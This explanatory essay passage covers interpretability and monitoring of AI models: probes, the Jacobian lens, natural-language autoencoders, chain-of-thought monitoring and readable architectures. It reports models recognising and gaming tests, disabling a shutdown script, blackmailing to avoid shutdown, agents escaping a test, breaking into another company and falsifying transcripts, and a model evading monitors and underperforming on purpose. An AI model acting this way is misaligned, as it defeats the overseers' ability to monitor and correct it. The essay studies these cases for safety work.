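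Anthropic's team followed a year later, on December 3, 2026, with *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). The update explains that the team had historically aimed to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable parts. It now gives more weight to research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team also studies how models reason and generalise, without always going down to the smallest parts.

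Lindsey's reasons include recent misbehaviour by Claude and other AI systems, which had attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Investigators wanted to know why a model had acted as it did, and they could not wait for a theory of the whole network. Anthropic also worried that models' written reasoning would reveal less as the models became more capable.

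### A model that recognised its tests

Both teams' approach draws partly on an audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Before releasing the model, Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests and found that the rate of misaligned behaviour had unexpectedly fallen to 0 percent. However, the model had become much better at recognising tests, and it deliberately chose the most ethical action when it recognised one.

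Lindsey's team took a steering vector, a list of numbers that represented "this is an evaluation", and subtracted it from the model's activations. The rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8 percent. The researchers did not have to explain how the model recognises a test or chooses an action. Features from sparse autoencoders did no better than the simple vector.

The 8 percent doesn't measure how the model behaves in ordinary use, because the subtraction removed only part of the model's awareness of the test, and changing activations can have side effects. But the result was enough to show that the perfect score was misleading, which is what Anthropic needed to know before the release.

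### Probes

Of these tools, the linear probe needs the least compute. It is a weighted sum of activations, with weights learned from labelled examples. A monitoring system can raise an alarm when the sum passes a threshold.

The model computes the activations anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. In a model with 8 billion weights and a residual stream of 4,000 numbers, the probe needs 4,000 multiplications per token, compared with about 8 billion for the model itself. Shallow Review's *Monitoring concepts*, a list of research in this area, includes safety classifiers that reuse a model's activations to save money and probes that track persuasion over long conversations.

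Researchers test a probe on labelled examples it was not trained on, preferably of a new kind. DeepMind's probe for harmful requests passed such a test almost perfectly. Labelled examples of a model strategically deceiving its developers are much harder to get, so researchers have to use substitutes. Nanda and colleagues warn that a lie detector might do very well on a test by catching only models that openly state they are going to lie. Such a detector would fail on a model that lies without saying so.

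A signal can also accompany a behaviour without causing it. Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026), at Anthropic, found two transcoder features that were both active when a model answered that grass is green. Both had labels related to green, but suppressing the first changed nothing, while suppressing the second changed the answer to "red". The first turned out to concern programmers' colour codes. When the researchers asked the model for the code for green, suppressing that feature made it give the code for blue.

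They found the same problem with features for desperation in Claude Haiku 4.5, using a scenario in which the model could blackmail someone to avoid a shutdown. Strengthening one feature made the model resort to blackmail, but strengthening others with similar descriptions did not. The researchers then asked Claude Opus 4.7 to pick out the feature that matters from groups of similar ones. On a scale where 0 is perfect and guessing averages 0.5, it scored 0.46 when given only the text that activates each feature most, and 0.36 when also given the words and later features that each one promotes. Someone who chooses what to monitor from labels alone could therefore easily choose the wrong feature.

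### The Jacobian lens

A probe tests for a concept that someone chose in advance. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which Shone and Dunlap used to read the outputs of neurons, can also reveal concepts that nobody was looking for. Anthropic introduced it in July 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The lens turns an activation into a ranked list of words that the activation tends to make the model produce, immediately or later.

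For each layer ℓ, the researchers calculate one matrix:

J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t)

Here h(ℓ, t) is the residual stream at layer ℓ and token t, and h(final, t′) is the stream after the last layer, at the same token or a later one. The expression on the right is the Jacobian, a table of how the final stream responds to small changes at layer ℓ. The average covers many pairs of tokens in 1,000 prompts. A table from a single prompt would also reflect what the model is doing with a concept in that prompt. Averaging leaves mostly the model's general tendency to put the concept into words.

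To read an activation h, the researchers skip the remaining layers and use the matrix instead:

lens(h) = softmax(W × norm(J(ℓ) × h))

The norm step rescales the result, W is the model's own unembedding matrix, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

In one experiment, the researchers told Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 in its head while copying the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall". They then read the activations at the token "ook", in the middle of "crookedly":

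| Layers | Words near the top of the list |
|---|---|
| earlier | arithmetic, math |
| intermediate | nine |
| later | seven |
| last few | edly |

The model squared 3 and then subtracted 2, although its output contained only the sentence about the painting. In the last few layers, the reading switches to the piece of text the model is about to write.

The researchers tested such readings by editing the activations behind them. They asked the model to think of a sport, and just before it answered, the lens showed "soccer". When they swapped the soccer direction for the rugby direction and left the rest of the activation unchanged, the model answered "rugby". Across 14 categories, including countries and animals, such swaps put the new word among the model's five most likely answers in 88 percent of trials.

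The lens was also useful for audits. It showed the words "reward" and "bias" in a model that Anthropic had trained to exploit biases in the system that graded it, and "secretly" and "trick" in one that tended to write malicious code. During some alignment tests it showed "fake" and "fictional", and removing the directions for those words brought out harmful behaviour that the model had not otherwise shown. This resembles the result with Sonnet 4.5's steering vector.

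The paper also uses the lens to explain a new kind of training. The researchers taught a model to state ethical principles if someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour then improved even when nobody interrupted it, and words such as "honest" appeared in the lens. Removing the directions for those words undid most of the improvement. This suggests that the directions the lens identifies affect what the model does as well as what it reports.

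### What the lens leaves out

The words in the lens account for at most 10 percent of the variation in the model's activations at any layer, but this small part strongly affects what the model can report. The researchers split their representations of concepts into a part inside the lens's vocabulary and a remainder, which held about 93 percent of the variation. Swapping the first part changed the item the model reported in 59 percent of trials, while swapping the remainder changed it in only 5 percent. The model still uses the remainder for a lot of other computation.

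For example, the researchers gave the model a passage set in the past and asked for the next word. The model continued in the past tense, so it was using the tense, but the word "past" never appeared in the lens. When they asked when the events took place, "past" appeared while the model read the same passage. A model can therefore be using a concept even when the word for it does not appear in the lens.

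The presence of a word in the lens's output also does not show what the model intends. A concept appeared more often when the model was told to ignore it than when it was not mentioned, and a bare mention could have nearly as strong an effect as an instruction to concentrate on it. If "poison" appears while an agent reads a chemistry paper, the agent may just be reading about poison. The lens also gives mostly noise in the first third of the layers, and its basic version covers only concepts that fit into one token.

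*A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, which Anthropic asked an outside researcher to write, calls the J-lens useful but limited. The reviewer expects it to help auditors form hypotheses about strange behaviour, which they would then test in other ways.

Reading the complete list of words takes much more computation than running a probe. For the model with 8 billion weights and a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, one reading takes about 530 million multiplications, or 7 percent of what the model needs to process a token. Reading 25 layers at every token would take more computation than running the model itself. But someone who wants to watch for a single word, such as "fake", can calculate its direction in advance and use it as a probe, which takes 4,000 multiplications per layer.

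The later J++ lens by Ayonrinde and Lindsey discards groups of tokens that give poor readings and adopts another variant's method of tracing effects back through the layers, that of the R-lens. In their tests, it showed the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than either earlier version. It takes no more compute to run because it still uses a single matrix per layer.

### Descriptions in sentences

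A reader still has to interpret a list of words such as "fake" and "leverage". In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues presented a method that describes an activation in ordinary sentences (*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*).

A natural language autoencoder uses two models. The summary *Natural Language Autoencoders* explains that a verbalizer turns an activation into text, and a reconstructor tries to recover the activation from that text alone. The two train together, and a description scores higher the closer the recovered activation is to the original. Nobody has to label the activations, because the original is the target. A sparse autoencoder applies the same idea, but uses a list of feature strengths instead of a paragraph.

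*AI Safety at the Frontier*, a digest of safety research, reports that the method helped audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. The method revealed that the model recognised evaluations without mentioning this in its text.

Accurate reconstruction is a stricter test than asking whether a description sounds plausible, but it tests the description as a whole. Suppose the verbalizer writes that the model suspects it is being tested and is worried about a patient. If the first statement is enough to recover most of the activation, the second could be invented, which for a monitoring system could be worse than having no description. Researchers could delete each statement in turn and see whether the reconstruction gets worse, but a true statement that repeats another would also seem unnecessary. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a critique of the new approach, objects that nobody can trace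 which part of the activation led to which part of the description.

The method is also slow, because the verbalizer writes one token at a time. If each description has 100 tokens, describing a single layer at every token of a 10,000-token transcript means writing a million tokens, so the method is better suited to examining selected moments in an audit than to watching everything a model does.

### Reasoning that models write out

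Developers already have one readable form that works at full speed. Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. An ordinary transformer can perform only a limited number of sequential steps between tokens, set by its number of layers. It handles longer calculations by writing down intermediate results and reading them back. This makes the text part of the computation, and anyone who knows the language can follow it. But the model doesn't have to write down everything it computes, so the text may not accurately reflect how it reached its answer.

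The written reasoning has no interpretability tax of its own, since the model produces it to get better answers. Monitoring it does take extra computation, usually because a second model has to read it. OpenAI monitors GPT-6 Astra this way whenever outside customers let it use tools, and describes the amount of computation as significant.

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down, which could have been a sign of self-preservation. Nanda and colleagues investigated by reading the model's written reasoning and never needed to look at its activations. The reasoning showed that the model was confused, because it had been given a set of mathematics problems to finish and could not both finish them and allow the shutdown. To test this explanation, the team stated in the prompt that the shutdown took priority over everything else, and the model then always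 complied.

A more serious case came in July 2026, when AI agents at OpenAI escaped from a cybersecurity test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Henry (2026), in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, quotes OpenAI's conclusion that its current system for monitoring agents' written reasoning, which was not running at the time, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in.

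Investigators from METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, a safety organisation, later worked from about 1,300 transcripts. METR found that the agents had researched how to fake, edit or delete their own transcripts. About 7 percent of the transcripts it evaluated contained small successful falsifications, and it could not rule out that it had missed better ones. As far as the published reports show, nobody examined the model's activations during or after the incident.

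### Less of the reasoning on the page

Earlier in 2026, OpenAI still described models' reasoning as generally easy to monitor. In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and less likely to include incriminating information in its reasoning. When OpenAI instructed Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on evaluations without being detected, and sometimes got past internal monitors on sabotage tasks.

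Controllability measures how well a model can control what it writes in its reasoning. Forkast, a news site, reports that the system card's figures are 16.1 percent for Sol and 60.9 percent for Astra. A model with a high score could more easily leave out what a monitor is looking for. According to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, Astra's monitorability was also significantly lower at most output lengths, so the difference does not come only from Astra writing less. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks* reports that in one evaluation, just telling Astra that a monitor was present could make it shorten its reasoning disproportionately.

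These results mostly show what Astra can do when somebody asks it to hide something. OpenAI found no sign of secret messages in innocent-looking text, and thinks the risk may largely be limited to tasks that need little reasoning. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. This is probably good news, but the drop is harder to interpret when the model has also become better at avoiding flags.

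Anthropic has seen a similar trend. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Monitoring becomes less useful for such a model because there is less text to read, even if the model isn't hiding anything.

Astra's design may add to the problem because it reportedly uses a looped transformer, which sends the residual stream through the same layers several times and can therefore do more steps before it writes a token. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture* (2026) found that several safety experts were less worried about Astra itself than about other companies copying and extending the technique. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, called for an industry-wide standard to keep reasoning readable.

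Developers can recover some of what is lost. *Monitoring Monitorability*, an OpenAI paper, shows that monitors do better when they can ask the model follow-up questions and read the reasoning behind its answers. But Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has written that the company's ability to rely on this kind of monitoring is "progressively diminishing", as *Astra Is Hard to Monitor* notes.

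This makes the need for tools that read activations more urgent, but it doesn't make the tools more reliable. 新浪网's *深度解读｜Anthropic可解释性研究转向* (2026), a Chinese summary of Lindsey's update, reports that the team does not yet consider white-box monitoring reliable enough to be the main defence. For now, white-box monitoring can catch some problems that text monitoring misses.

### What a clean result is worth

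Researchers who still want full understanding object that partial tools can find a problem but cannot show that there are no others. Nanda agrees with much of this. *Whatever the Odds* (Henry, 2026) quotes Nanda as optimistic that interpretability can demonstrate misalignment, "but failure to do so tells us little".

How much a clean audit result lowers the probability of a problem depends on how often the audit finds problems that exist. Suppose that one model in ten has a dangerous hidden tendency, and that the audit never raises a false alarm. If the audit finds 60 percent of such tendencies, a clean result lowers the probability that the model has one from 10 percent to about 4 percent. If it finds only 5 percent, the probability falls only to about 9.5 percent. Researchers can measure the detection rate by planting tendencies themselves, but those that arise during ordinary training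 might be much harder to find.

Attempts at a full explanation at least keep track of what they leave unexplained. Anthropic's attribution graphs include error terms, and parameter decomposition shows how much the model's predictions change when only the labelled parts are kept. A probe for harmful requests, by contrast, doesn't estimate how much else is going on in the model. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a mostly favourable review of DeepMind's approach, finds a similar gap in DeepMind's proxy tasks and asks how researchers would notice that a task had stopped measuring what they care about.

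Some critics also doubt that short-term goals lead to deep discoveries. One commenter on DeepMind's announcement asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin having to predict a theory's practical effects before inventing it. Others replied that nearly all progress comes from small improvements, which could greatly reduce the risk even if they never solve the whole problem. Cammarata, whose essay appeared almost a year later, thinks the field gave up on studying networks directly because it had misread the evidence. If that is right, DeepMind's disappointment reflects the methods of the time more than the limits of what is possible.

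Supporters of partial tools can answer that an unfinished account of the whole model also leaves gaps, and that several imperfect tools together may miss very little. If three tools each missed 40 percent of dangerous tendencies and their failures were independent, all three would miss 6.4 percent. But the J-lens and the monitoring of written reasoning could miss the same tendencies, because both depend on concepts that the model is ready to put into words. A tendency could affect the model's actions without being such a concept, as the past tense affected its next word.

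## Whether a readable form can run fast enough

A probe adds almost no computation because the matrices still run the model. A form that people can read from end to end would have to replace those matrices. It would then compete with dense matrix multiplication, which engineers have tuned today's chips and software to do.

### Why chips favour dense matrices

Language models run mostly on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do thousands of calculations at once. A GPU keeps the weights in a large, slow main memory and has much smaller, faster memories next to its arithmetic circuits. *FlashKAT* (Raffel and Chen, 2025) cites measurements on Nvidia's A100 chip in which a number took about 466 clock cycles to arrive from main memory and 29 from one of the small memories.

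A fast program therefore fetches each number once and uses it many times. Dense matrices make this easy. The GPU copies a rectangular block of weights and a block of activations into nearby memory, then multiplies every row of one by every column of the other. With blocks 128 numbers wide, it uses each number 128 times. The GPU needs no addresses, because a weight's position in the block determines which activations it multiplies.

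GPUs have special circuits for multiplying matrices, called tensor cores. On Nvidia's H100, according to Gao and colleagues, the tensor cores can do about 989 trillion operations a second, while all the other circuits together can do about 60 trillion. Scattered nonzero weights usually can't use the tensor cores, so a program that handles them separately has to skip about 94 percent of the operations just to match the tensor cores' speed.

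### One matrix, dense and sparse

This example compares a matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns to a sparse version that keeps one weight in a thousand. Each weight and activation takes 2 bytes. In the sparse version, each weight also needs a 2-byte row number and a 2-byte column number. Each weight requires one multiplication and one addition per token.

| For one token | Dense | Sparse | Saving |
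|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 16.8 million | 16,777 | 1,000 times |
| Operations | 33.6 million | 33,554 | 1,000 times |
| Bytes for weights and addresses | 33.6 million | 100,663 | 333 times |
| Bytes for activations, in and out | 16,384 | 16,384 | none |
| Total bytes | 33.6 million | 117,047 | 287 times |

An H100 can read about 3.35 trillion bytes a second from main memory. For a single token, the dense version takes 10 microseconds to read the weights and only 0.03 to do the arithmetic, so cutting the arithmetic hardly helps. The sparse version reads 1/287 as many bytes, which would take 0.035 microseconds at that rate. But even the smallest read from main memory takes roughly a third of a microsecond, so the sparse version can be at most about thirty times faster.

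Companies usually process many tokens together so that they can use each weight they fetch for all of them. With 1,024 tokens, the dense version does 34 billion operations in about 35 microseconds. The sparse version does a thousandth as many operations, which take only 0.6 microseconds even on the slower circuits. But it still has to read 1,024 lists of activations and write 1,024 more, and moving those nearly 17 million bytes takes 5 microseconds. The multiplication is therefore only seven times faster. If the program has to fetch an activation again each time a weight is applied to it, about four times on average, the multiplication is less than three times faster.

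These estimates assume perfect software. In practice, Gao and colleagues found that sparse programs on the ordinary circuits were faster than the tensor cores only when fewer than 1% of the weights were nonzero.

### Training, running and extra size

Weight-sparse transformers need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense ones of similar ability, and that figure combines costs with different causes.

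Sparse networks run slowly partly because their matrices are larger. If a sparse network needs matrices 16 times as wide and 16 times as tall to match a dense one, they have 256 times as many entries. If one entry in a thousand is nonzero, the sparse network has only about a quarter as many nonzero weights as the dense one, but tensor cores that process every entry do 256 times the work. Better software for running sparse networks could avoid some of this extra work.

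It would not reduce the computation needed for training as much, because Gao and colleagues' training program also calculates adjustments for the zero entries, which requires multiplying two dense matrices. The optimiser also stores running averages for every entry. When the researchers kept only the most important averages, the networks learned noticeably worse.

A developer trains a model once but runs it for every token, so a form that is slow to train but fast to run could still be practical. Weight-sparse transformers are currently slow to train and slow to run. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review from November 2026, still lists the cost of training them and their loss of readability at larger sizes as problems.

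### Faster ways to use zeros

Recent Nvidia chips can skip zeros when at least two of every four neighbouring weights are zero. This at most doubles the speed, and Gao and colleagues generally gained less. A matrix with one nonzero weight in a thousand would almost always fit this pattern, but it would still run at most twice as fast. A matrix with exactly two zeros in every four weights gets the speedup but isn't readable, because a neuron with 4,096 inputs would still have 2,048 connections.

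Zeros among the activations have recently become more useful for speeding up models. In *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models*, Cetin, Peluchetti and colleagues (2026) at Sakana AI and Nvidia trained language models with a small penalty on active neurons. In a model with 2 billion parameters, an average of only 24 neurons per layer were active at each token, and accuracy on common tasks fell only from 49.1 to 48.8 percent with the penalty. Their software packs the nonzero values together as the GPU finishes each block, whereas older software needed a separate pass over the data to collect them. The model ran 20.5 percent faster and trained 21.9 percent faster.

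That is a modest gain for layers in which more than 99 percent of the activations are zero. It is modest mainly because the model has to compute every neuron's gate to find out which neurons are active, and this uses one of the MLP's three matrices in full. If MLPs account for 80 percent of a model's arithmetic, skipping the other two matrices completely would save 53 percent of the total and roughly double the speed. Irregular memory access presumably explains much of the remaining shortfall.

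Here speed and readability may go together, since a person would have a few dozen active neurons to read in each layer instead of thousands. But Cetin and colleagues did not test whether those neurons have clear meanings, and the weights between them stay dense. Some tokens also activated more than ten times as many neurons as the average. The tokens that activated the most neurons were often informative words such as "formaldehyde", while those that activated the fewest were fragments of web links, so the network's processing may be hardest to read on the words that matter most to a reader. In Gao and colleagues' own networks, some sparsity in the activations helped, but too much worsened the trade-off between ability and readability.

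A chip designed for scattered weights could avoid some of the waste. Gao and colleagues doubt that it could ever match a dense chip, because the wiring needed to carry any weight to any circuit would take up space that a dense chip uses for arithmetic. Their argument about how much arithmetic fits on a chip seems sound, but it doesn't address how much a sparse network needs. If a sparse network needed a quarter as many multiplications, as in the example above, a chip with a tenth of the arithmetic density would take 2.5 times as long. A developer might accept that slowdown, although training would still be a problem.

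### Networks made of logic gates

Logic-gate networks don't use multiplication. A logic gate takes two bits and returns a single bit. For example, AND returns 1 if both inputs are 1, and XOR returns 1 if exactly one is. There are 16 possible gates, because each of the four input combinations can give either 0 or 1.

Training works by small adjustments, but a logic gate can't change slightly. *Overcoming Kernel Redundancy for Scaling Logic Gate Networks* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual solution. During training, each gate is a weighted mixture of all 16 possible two-input operations, and afterwards it becomes the operation with the largest weight. Suppose a gate is 70 percent AND and 30 percent OR. Given 1 and 0, the mixture returns 0.3, but the finished gate is AND and returns 0. Such differences can noticeably reduce accuracy in deep networks.

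The finished network is fast because it is made of simple operations on bits. *Differentiable Logic Gate Networks for Low-Latency EEG Classification on Edge Devices* (2026) reports on networks that classify recordings of brain activity. At 500,000 parameters, the logic version took about 0.2 milliseconds, 2.9 times faster than an ordinary network, and its running time hardly changed as the model grew tenfold.

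So far these networks have worked only on tasks far smaller than writing text. *From MNIST to ImageNet* (Brändle, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) reports that most earlier tests involved ten categories or fewer, and its own tests went up to 2,000. A language model selects from more than 100,000 tokens at every step. Park and colleagues also found that widening a network that classifies photographs stopped improving its accuracy, because many of the added groups of gates did nearly the same thing. Accuracy improved again when the network could select different groups for different images.

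Training is also becoming easier. In *Light Differentiable Logic Gate Networks*, Rüttgers, Aczel and colleagues (2025) described each gate with a quarter as many numbers, and training then needed 8.5 times fewer steps. *Knowledge Distillation from Neural Networks to Differentiable Logic Networks* (2026) describes training logic networks to imitate an ordinary network, which made them more accurate in tests on 20 tabular datasets without making them slower to run. *How to Turn an Attention Neural Network into an Interpretable Hard-Logic Predicate* (2026) reports the closest result for language, a pretrained transformer converted into a logic circuit that classifies text. According to the paper, no earlier conversion is known to have reported an accuracy on such a task.

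A person can follow a small logic network, but gates alone do not make a computation readable. Every language model already runs on chips made of logic gates, and that does not make it readable. Logic-gate networks are mainly easier for computers to check. In *Logic Gate Neural Networks are Good for Verification*, Kresse, Yu and colleagues (2025) translated them into problems for a SAT solver, a program that searches for true-or-false values that satisfy a list of conditions. The solver looks for an input that breaks a rule, and if it proves that none exists, the rule holds for every possible input. The researchers checked robustness and fairness this way on five datasets. Tegmark and Omohundro wanted this kind of proof, but someone would first have to express a rule such as "never deceive the user" in bits.

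### Kolmogorov–Arnold networks

In 2024, a team led by Ziming Liu, a student in Tegmark's lab at MIT, proposed a different readable form. In a Kolmogorov–Arnold network (KAN), each connection has its own learned curve instead of a single weight, and the neurons only add up their inputs. The name comes from a theorem that, over a limited range, any continuous function of several variables can be built from addition and functions of one variable.

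Multiplication is a simple example:

xy = ((x + y)² − (x − y)²) / 4

For 3 and 5, this gives (64 − 4) / 4 = 15. A KAN can do the calculation in two layers. The first layer computes the sum and the difference, and the second squares both, subtracts one square from the other and divides by 4. Someone who plotted the curves would see straight lines and two parabolas, and could write down the formula.

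KANs did well in early tests on small scientific problems. Scientific American's *An Alternative to Conventional Neural Networks Could Help Reveal What AI Is* reported that a KAN with 200 parameters did better on a question about mathematical knots than an ordinary network with about 300,000. But a KAN took about ten times as long to train as an ordinary network with the same number of parameters. MIT Technology Review's *A new way to build neural networks could make AI more understandable* pointed out that the team had tested readability only on simple artificial data.

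Raffel and Chen explain part of why KANs are slow. An ordinary connection takes two operations, while a KAN connection takes up to 204. A later design, the Kolmogorov–Arnold transformer, reduced the arithmetic nearly to the ordinary level but still trained up to 123 times slower than a standard transformer of the same size. The delay arose because many parallel calculations had to update the same few numbers in memory and spent most of their time waiting for each other. Raffel and Chen rewrote the software so that each group of calculations added up its updates in nearby memory before applying them to the shared numbers. For a model with 22 million parameters, training speed rose from 43 to 3,742 images a second, compared with 5,312 for the standard transformer.

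Poor software can thus account for most of the slowdown that seems to come from making a model readable. But the models that Raffel and Chen tested lack much of what makes a KAN readable, because the inputs to a layer share eight learned curves and an ordinary dense matrix then combines the results.

In *Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks for Small Language Models*, Alves and Vicente (2026) tested the original, more readable kind of Kolmogorov-Arnold network in a model with about 10 million parameters, trained on conversations with an imaginary fish. They could plot all 884,736 of its curves. Among the most active curves in each layer, 93 percent closely matched a simple formula such as a cubic. However, the researchers had allowed the curves very little detail. When they allowed more, the share fell to 19 percent and then to 13 percent, and the model did not predict text any better. Simple formulas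 also matched about 63 percent of the most active curves in an untrained model, so part of the simplicity came from the design rather than from training.

KANs also did not make better language models. Several faster KAN variants scored about the same as ordinary networks on grammar tests, but their feed-forward layers took 4.5 to 9.2 times as long to run as the MLPs they replaced, with almost the same amount of arithmetic. In a larger test with 286 million parameters, a KAN variant did worse than the ordinary design.

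As of late 2026, the case for KANs is still strongest on small scientific tasks. *Sample-Efficiency of Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (Riehl, El-Baklish and colleagues, 2026) found that KANs needed about 40 percent fewer examples than ordinary networks to learn physics equations and simple control tasks, though with more training, ordinary networks nearly caught up on the control tasks. *Scalability Analysis of Distributed Kolmogorov-Arnold Network Training on High-Performance Computing Systems* (Chen, García-Selfa and Quesada Barriuso, 2026) covers KANs trained on a supercomputer, but the largest had only 21,542 parameters.

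### A fast model beside a readable one

Riehl and colleagues suggest training a KAN while examples are scarce, then training an ordinary network that needs less compute to imitate it. More generally, a developer could use a fast, opaque model for the task and a slow, readable one to explain the fast one. The bridges between sparse and dense networks are an attempt at this, starting from the opaque model.

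A network trained to imitate another matches it less reliably than a compiled program matches its source code. A compiler follows rules that preserve what the program does, while training only makes the two networks similar on the training examples, and they may differ on other inputs.

*Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2023) gives evidence that they do. Its researchers trained transformers on nested brackets and code completion, then made simplified versions. These matched the originals well on familiar kinds of input and less well on new kinds. Sometimes the simplified version failed on a new kind of input that the original handled correctly, and sometimes the original failed where the simplified version succeeded. The second case would be worse for safety, because a readable model that behaved well in an unfamiliar situation would give false reassurance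 about the original model in use.

Developers therefore need to test the pair on unfamiliar inputs. *Position* (2026) argues that an explanation should predict when a model will fail and which changes would alter its behaviour. Madsen and colleagues require that any change used to test an explanation be of a kind that appeared in the model's training. Blanking out words is a fair test for a model trained to fill in blanks, but another model might react to the blanks themselves.

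Random testing gives only limited assurance. If two models agree on a million randomly chosen requests, a tester can be 95 percent confident that they disagree on fewer than about 3 in a million. A service that handles a billion requests a day could still have 3,000 disagreements daily. Someone trying to get around the safeguards would also search deliberately for requests on which the models disagree.

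The alternative is to use the readable model to check the fast one while it is in service. If the readable model costs 1,000 times as much to run, checking one request in a thousand doubles the running cost and leaves the other 999 unchecked. A company could reserve the checks for risky actions, such as an agent's attempt to change security settings, but it would need a cheaper way to recognise them.

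The readable model would also have to be nearly as capable as the fast one. Suppose it disagrees with the fast model on 10 percent of requests because it is weaker, while a dangerous difference occurs in one request in 100,000. Then only about one disagreement in 10,000 would be dangerous, and people would soon stop checking them. Current readable networks are far too small to avoid this problem when compared with a frontier system.

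It would be safer to derive the fast model from the readable one by steps that cannot change the result. For example, two successive matrices with no operation between them can be multiplied into one. For small logic circuits, a SAT solver can check whether two versions ever give different answers. Neither method works yet for a large language model, because training produces its matrices directly and there is no readable original to start from.

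## Whether reading a model would be enough to control it

Even if researchers solved the speed problem and could give an AI company a readable version of its best model, the company would still have to use that version to control the model. That could mean predicting what the model will do, detecting bad intentions, changing the model reliably, or proving limits on what it can do. Some of this work requires only a few labelled parts, but a proof can fail because one part is missing.

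### How much each kind of control requires

People can predict what a model does in one kind of situation if they have a faithful account of the mechanism it uses there. OpenAI's researchers correctly predicted their sparse network's mistakes on long nested lists when they understood only a tiny part of the network. Predicting a model's behaviour in general is much harder, because any part missing from the account might matter in the next situation. Even a complete account may not be enough. The chess programs of the 1990s were ordinary code, and their programmers could read every line. They could predict that a program would probably beat them, but not which move it would choose unless they ran it. An AI agent's next step also depends on what websites and people send back, which a readable model doesn't include.

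A single reliable signal, such as a probe, can catch some bad intentions even if people don't understand the rest of the model, but showing that a model has no bad intentions requires understanding all of it. If people understood 99 percent of the neurons in a model with a million, 10,000 would remain unexplained. About 200 neurons were enough for the circuit in Llama that matches verbs to subjects, so the unexplained neurons could contain 50 circuits of that size.

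The blog Astral Codex Ten describes the hope of finding the circuits that cause dishonesty and redesigning them. To do this reliably, people would have to know what causes the behaviour, whether anything else in the model can cause it, and what else the change would affect. Claude 3.5 Haiku seemed to get from Dallas to Austin by both a two-step route and a shortcut, so removing one of them might not change the answer. A circuit for lying might also help a model recognise fraud or write a novel about a liar. Neel Nanda, discussing *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025) with readers, thought that making an AI unable to imitate a deceptive person was undesirable and probably impossible. Researchers can already steer models with single neurons, but this only changes how likely a behaviour is.

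A proven limit has to hold for every input, so an account of the model must include everything that could break the limit. An approximation is acceptable only if somebody can bound its error. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, hoped for something close to this in April 2025, when he wrote that looking inside models might let developers systematically block all jailbreaks, the tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards. Companies avoid AI in many financial and safety-critical settings because nobody can fully set limits on its behaviour.

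Some limits come from outside the model. If the access controls work, an agent without a password for the payment system cannot move money, whatever it intends, and people can know this without reading the model's weights.

### A dangerous plan without a safe design

Yudkowsky argues in *AGI Ruin* that being able to read a model would not be enough to control it. If a careful company finds a plan to kill people inside a model too weak to carry it out, the company can refuse to run the model, but it still doesn't know how to build a stronger one without such a plan, and a less careful competitor may go ahead anyway. Yudkowsky also doubts that people could check the plans of a system much smarter than they are, because the plans take effect in a world that nobody fully understands. Similarly, a chemist can read a drug's entire chemical formula but cannot tell from the formula alone whether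 the drug will cause cancer ten years later.

Supporters can reply that engineers often arrive at safe designs by learning why unsafe ones failed. Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability* compares this to debugging software. Researchers would trace a problem to particular parts of the model and the training data behind them, then repair it. If they knew which examples had led to the problem, they could leave those out when training the next model. This is a good reply as long as strong models fail for the same reasons as weak ones. But some problems might appear only in models capable enough to hide them, so researchers would have nothing to trace in weaker models.

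Yudkowsky's other warning is about training a model against a detector. Suppose an activation consists of two numbers, and a plan to deceive appears as (2, 0). A probe reads the first number, and so does the later layer that carries out the plan. Training penalises the model whenever the probe's score is high. The penalty disappears if the model stops planning to deceive, which is what the developers want. It also disappears if the plan moves to (0, 2) and the later layer reads the second number instead. The model then behaves exactly as before, but the probe's score has fallen from 2 to 0. The bakery's recipes could be scrambled because of the same freedom to rearrange a model's internal numbers without changing its behaviour.

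Developers can avoid some of this by using the detector only as a test. In the earlier example, one model in ten has a dangerous tendency, and the audit finds 60 percent of these tendencies. If a developer discards every model that fails and starts a fresh run, the model that finally passes will be dangerous about 4 percent of the time, the same as if the first model had passed.

The test becomes less useful if developers also use it to choose their training methods. The method in this example passes the audit 94 percent of the time. Another method might produce a dangerous model half the time but pass every time, because the audit always misses that form of danger. A developer who preferred the method with the better record would pick the worse one. To guard against this, a company could withhold some detectors from the people who design the training and use those detectors only at the end.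 Yudkowsky's point about stronger systems would still apply, because a developer can use a good test only to decide which models to reject.

### Why interpretability may miss deception

A deceptive model can write whatever its developers want to read, but faking its internal computation should be much harder. Nanda once thought this made interpretability the only realistic path to highly reliable safeguards, but had given up that view by the 2025 post.

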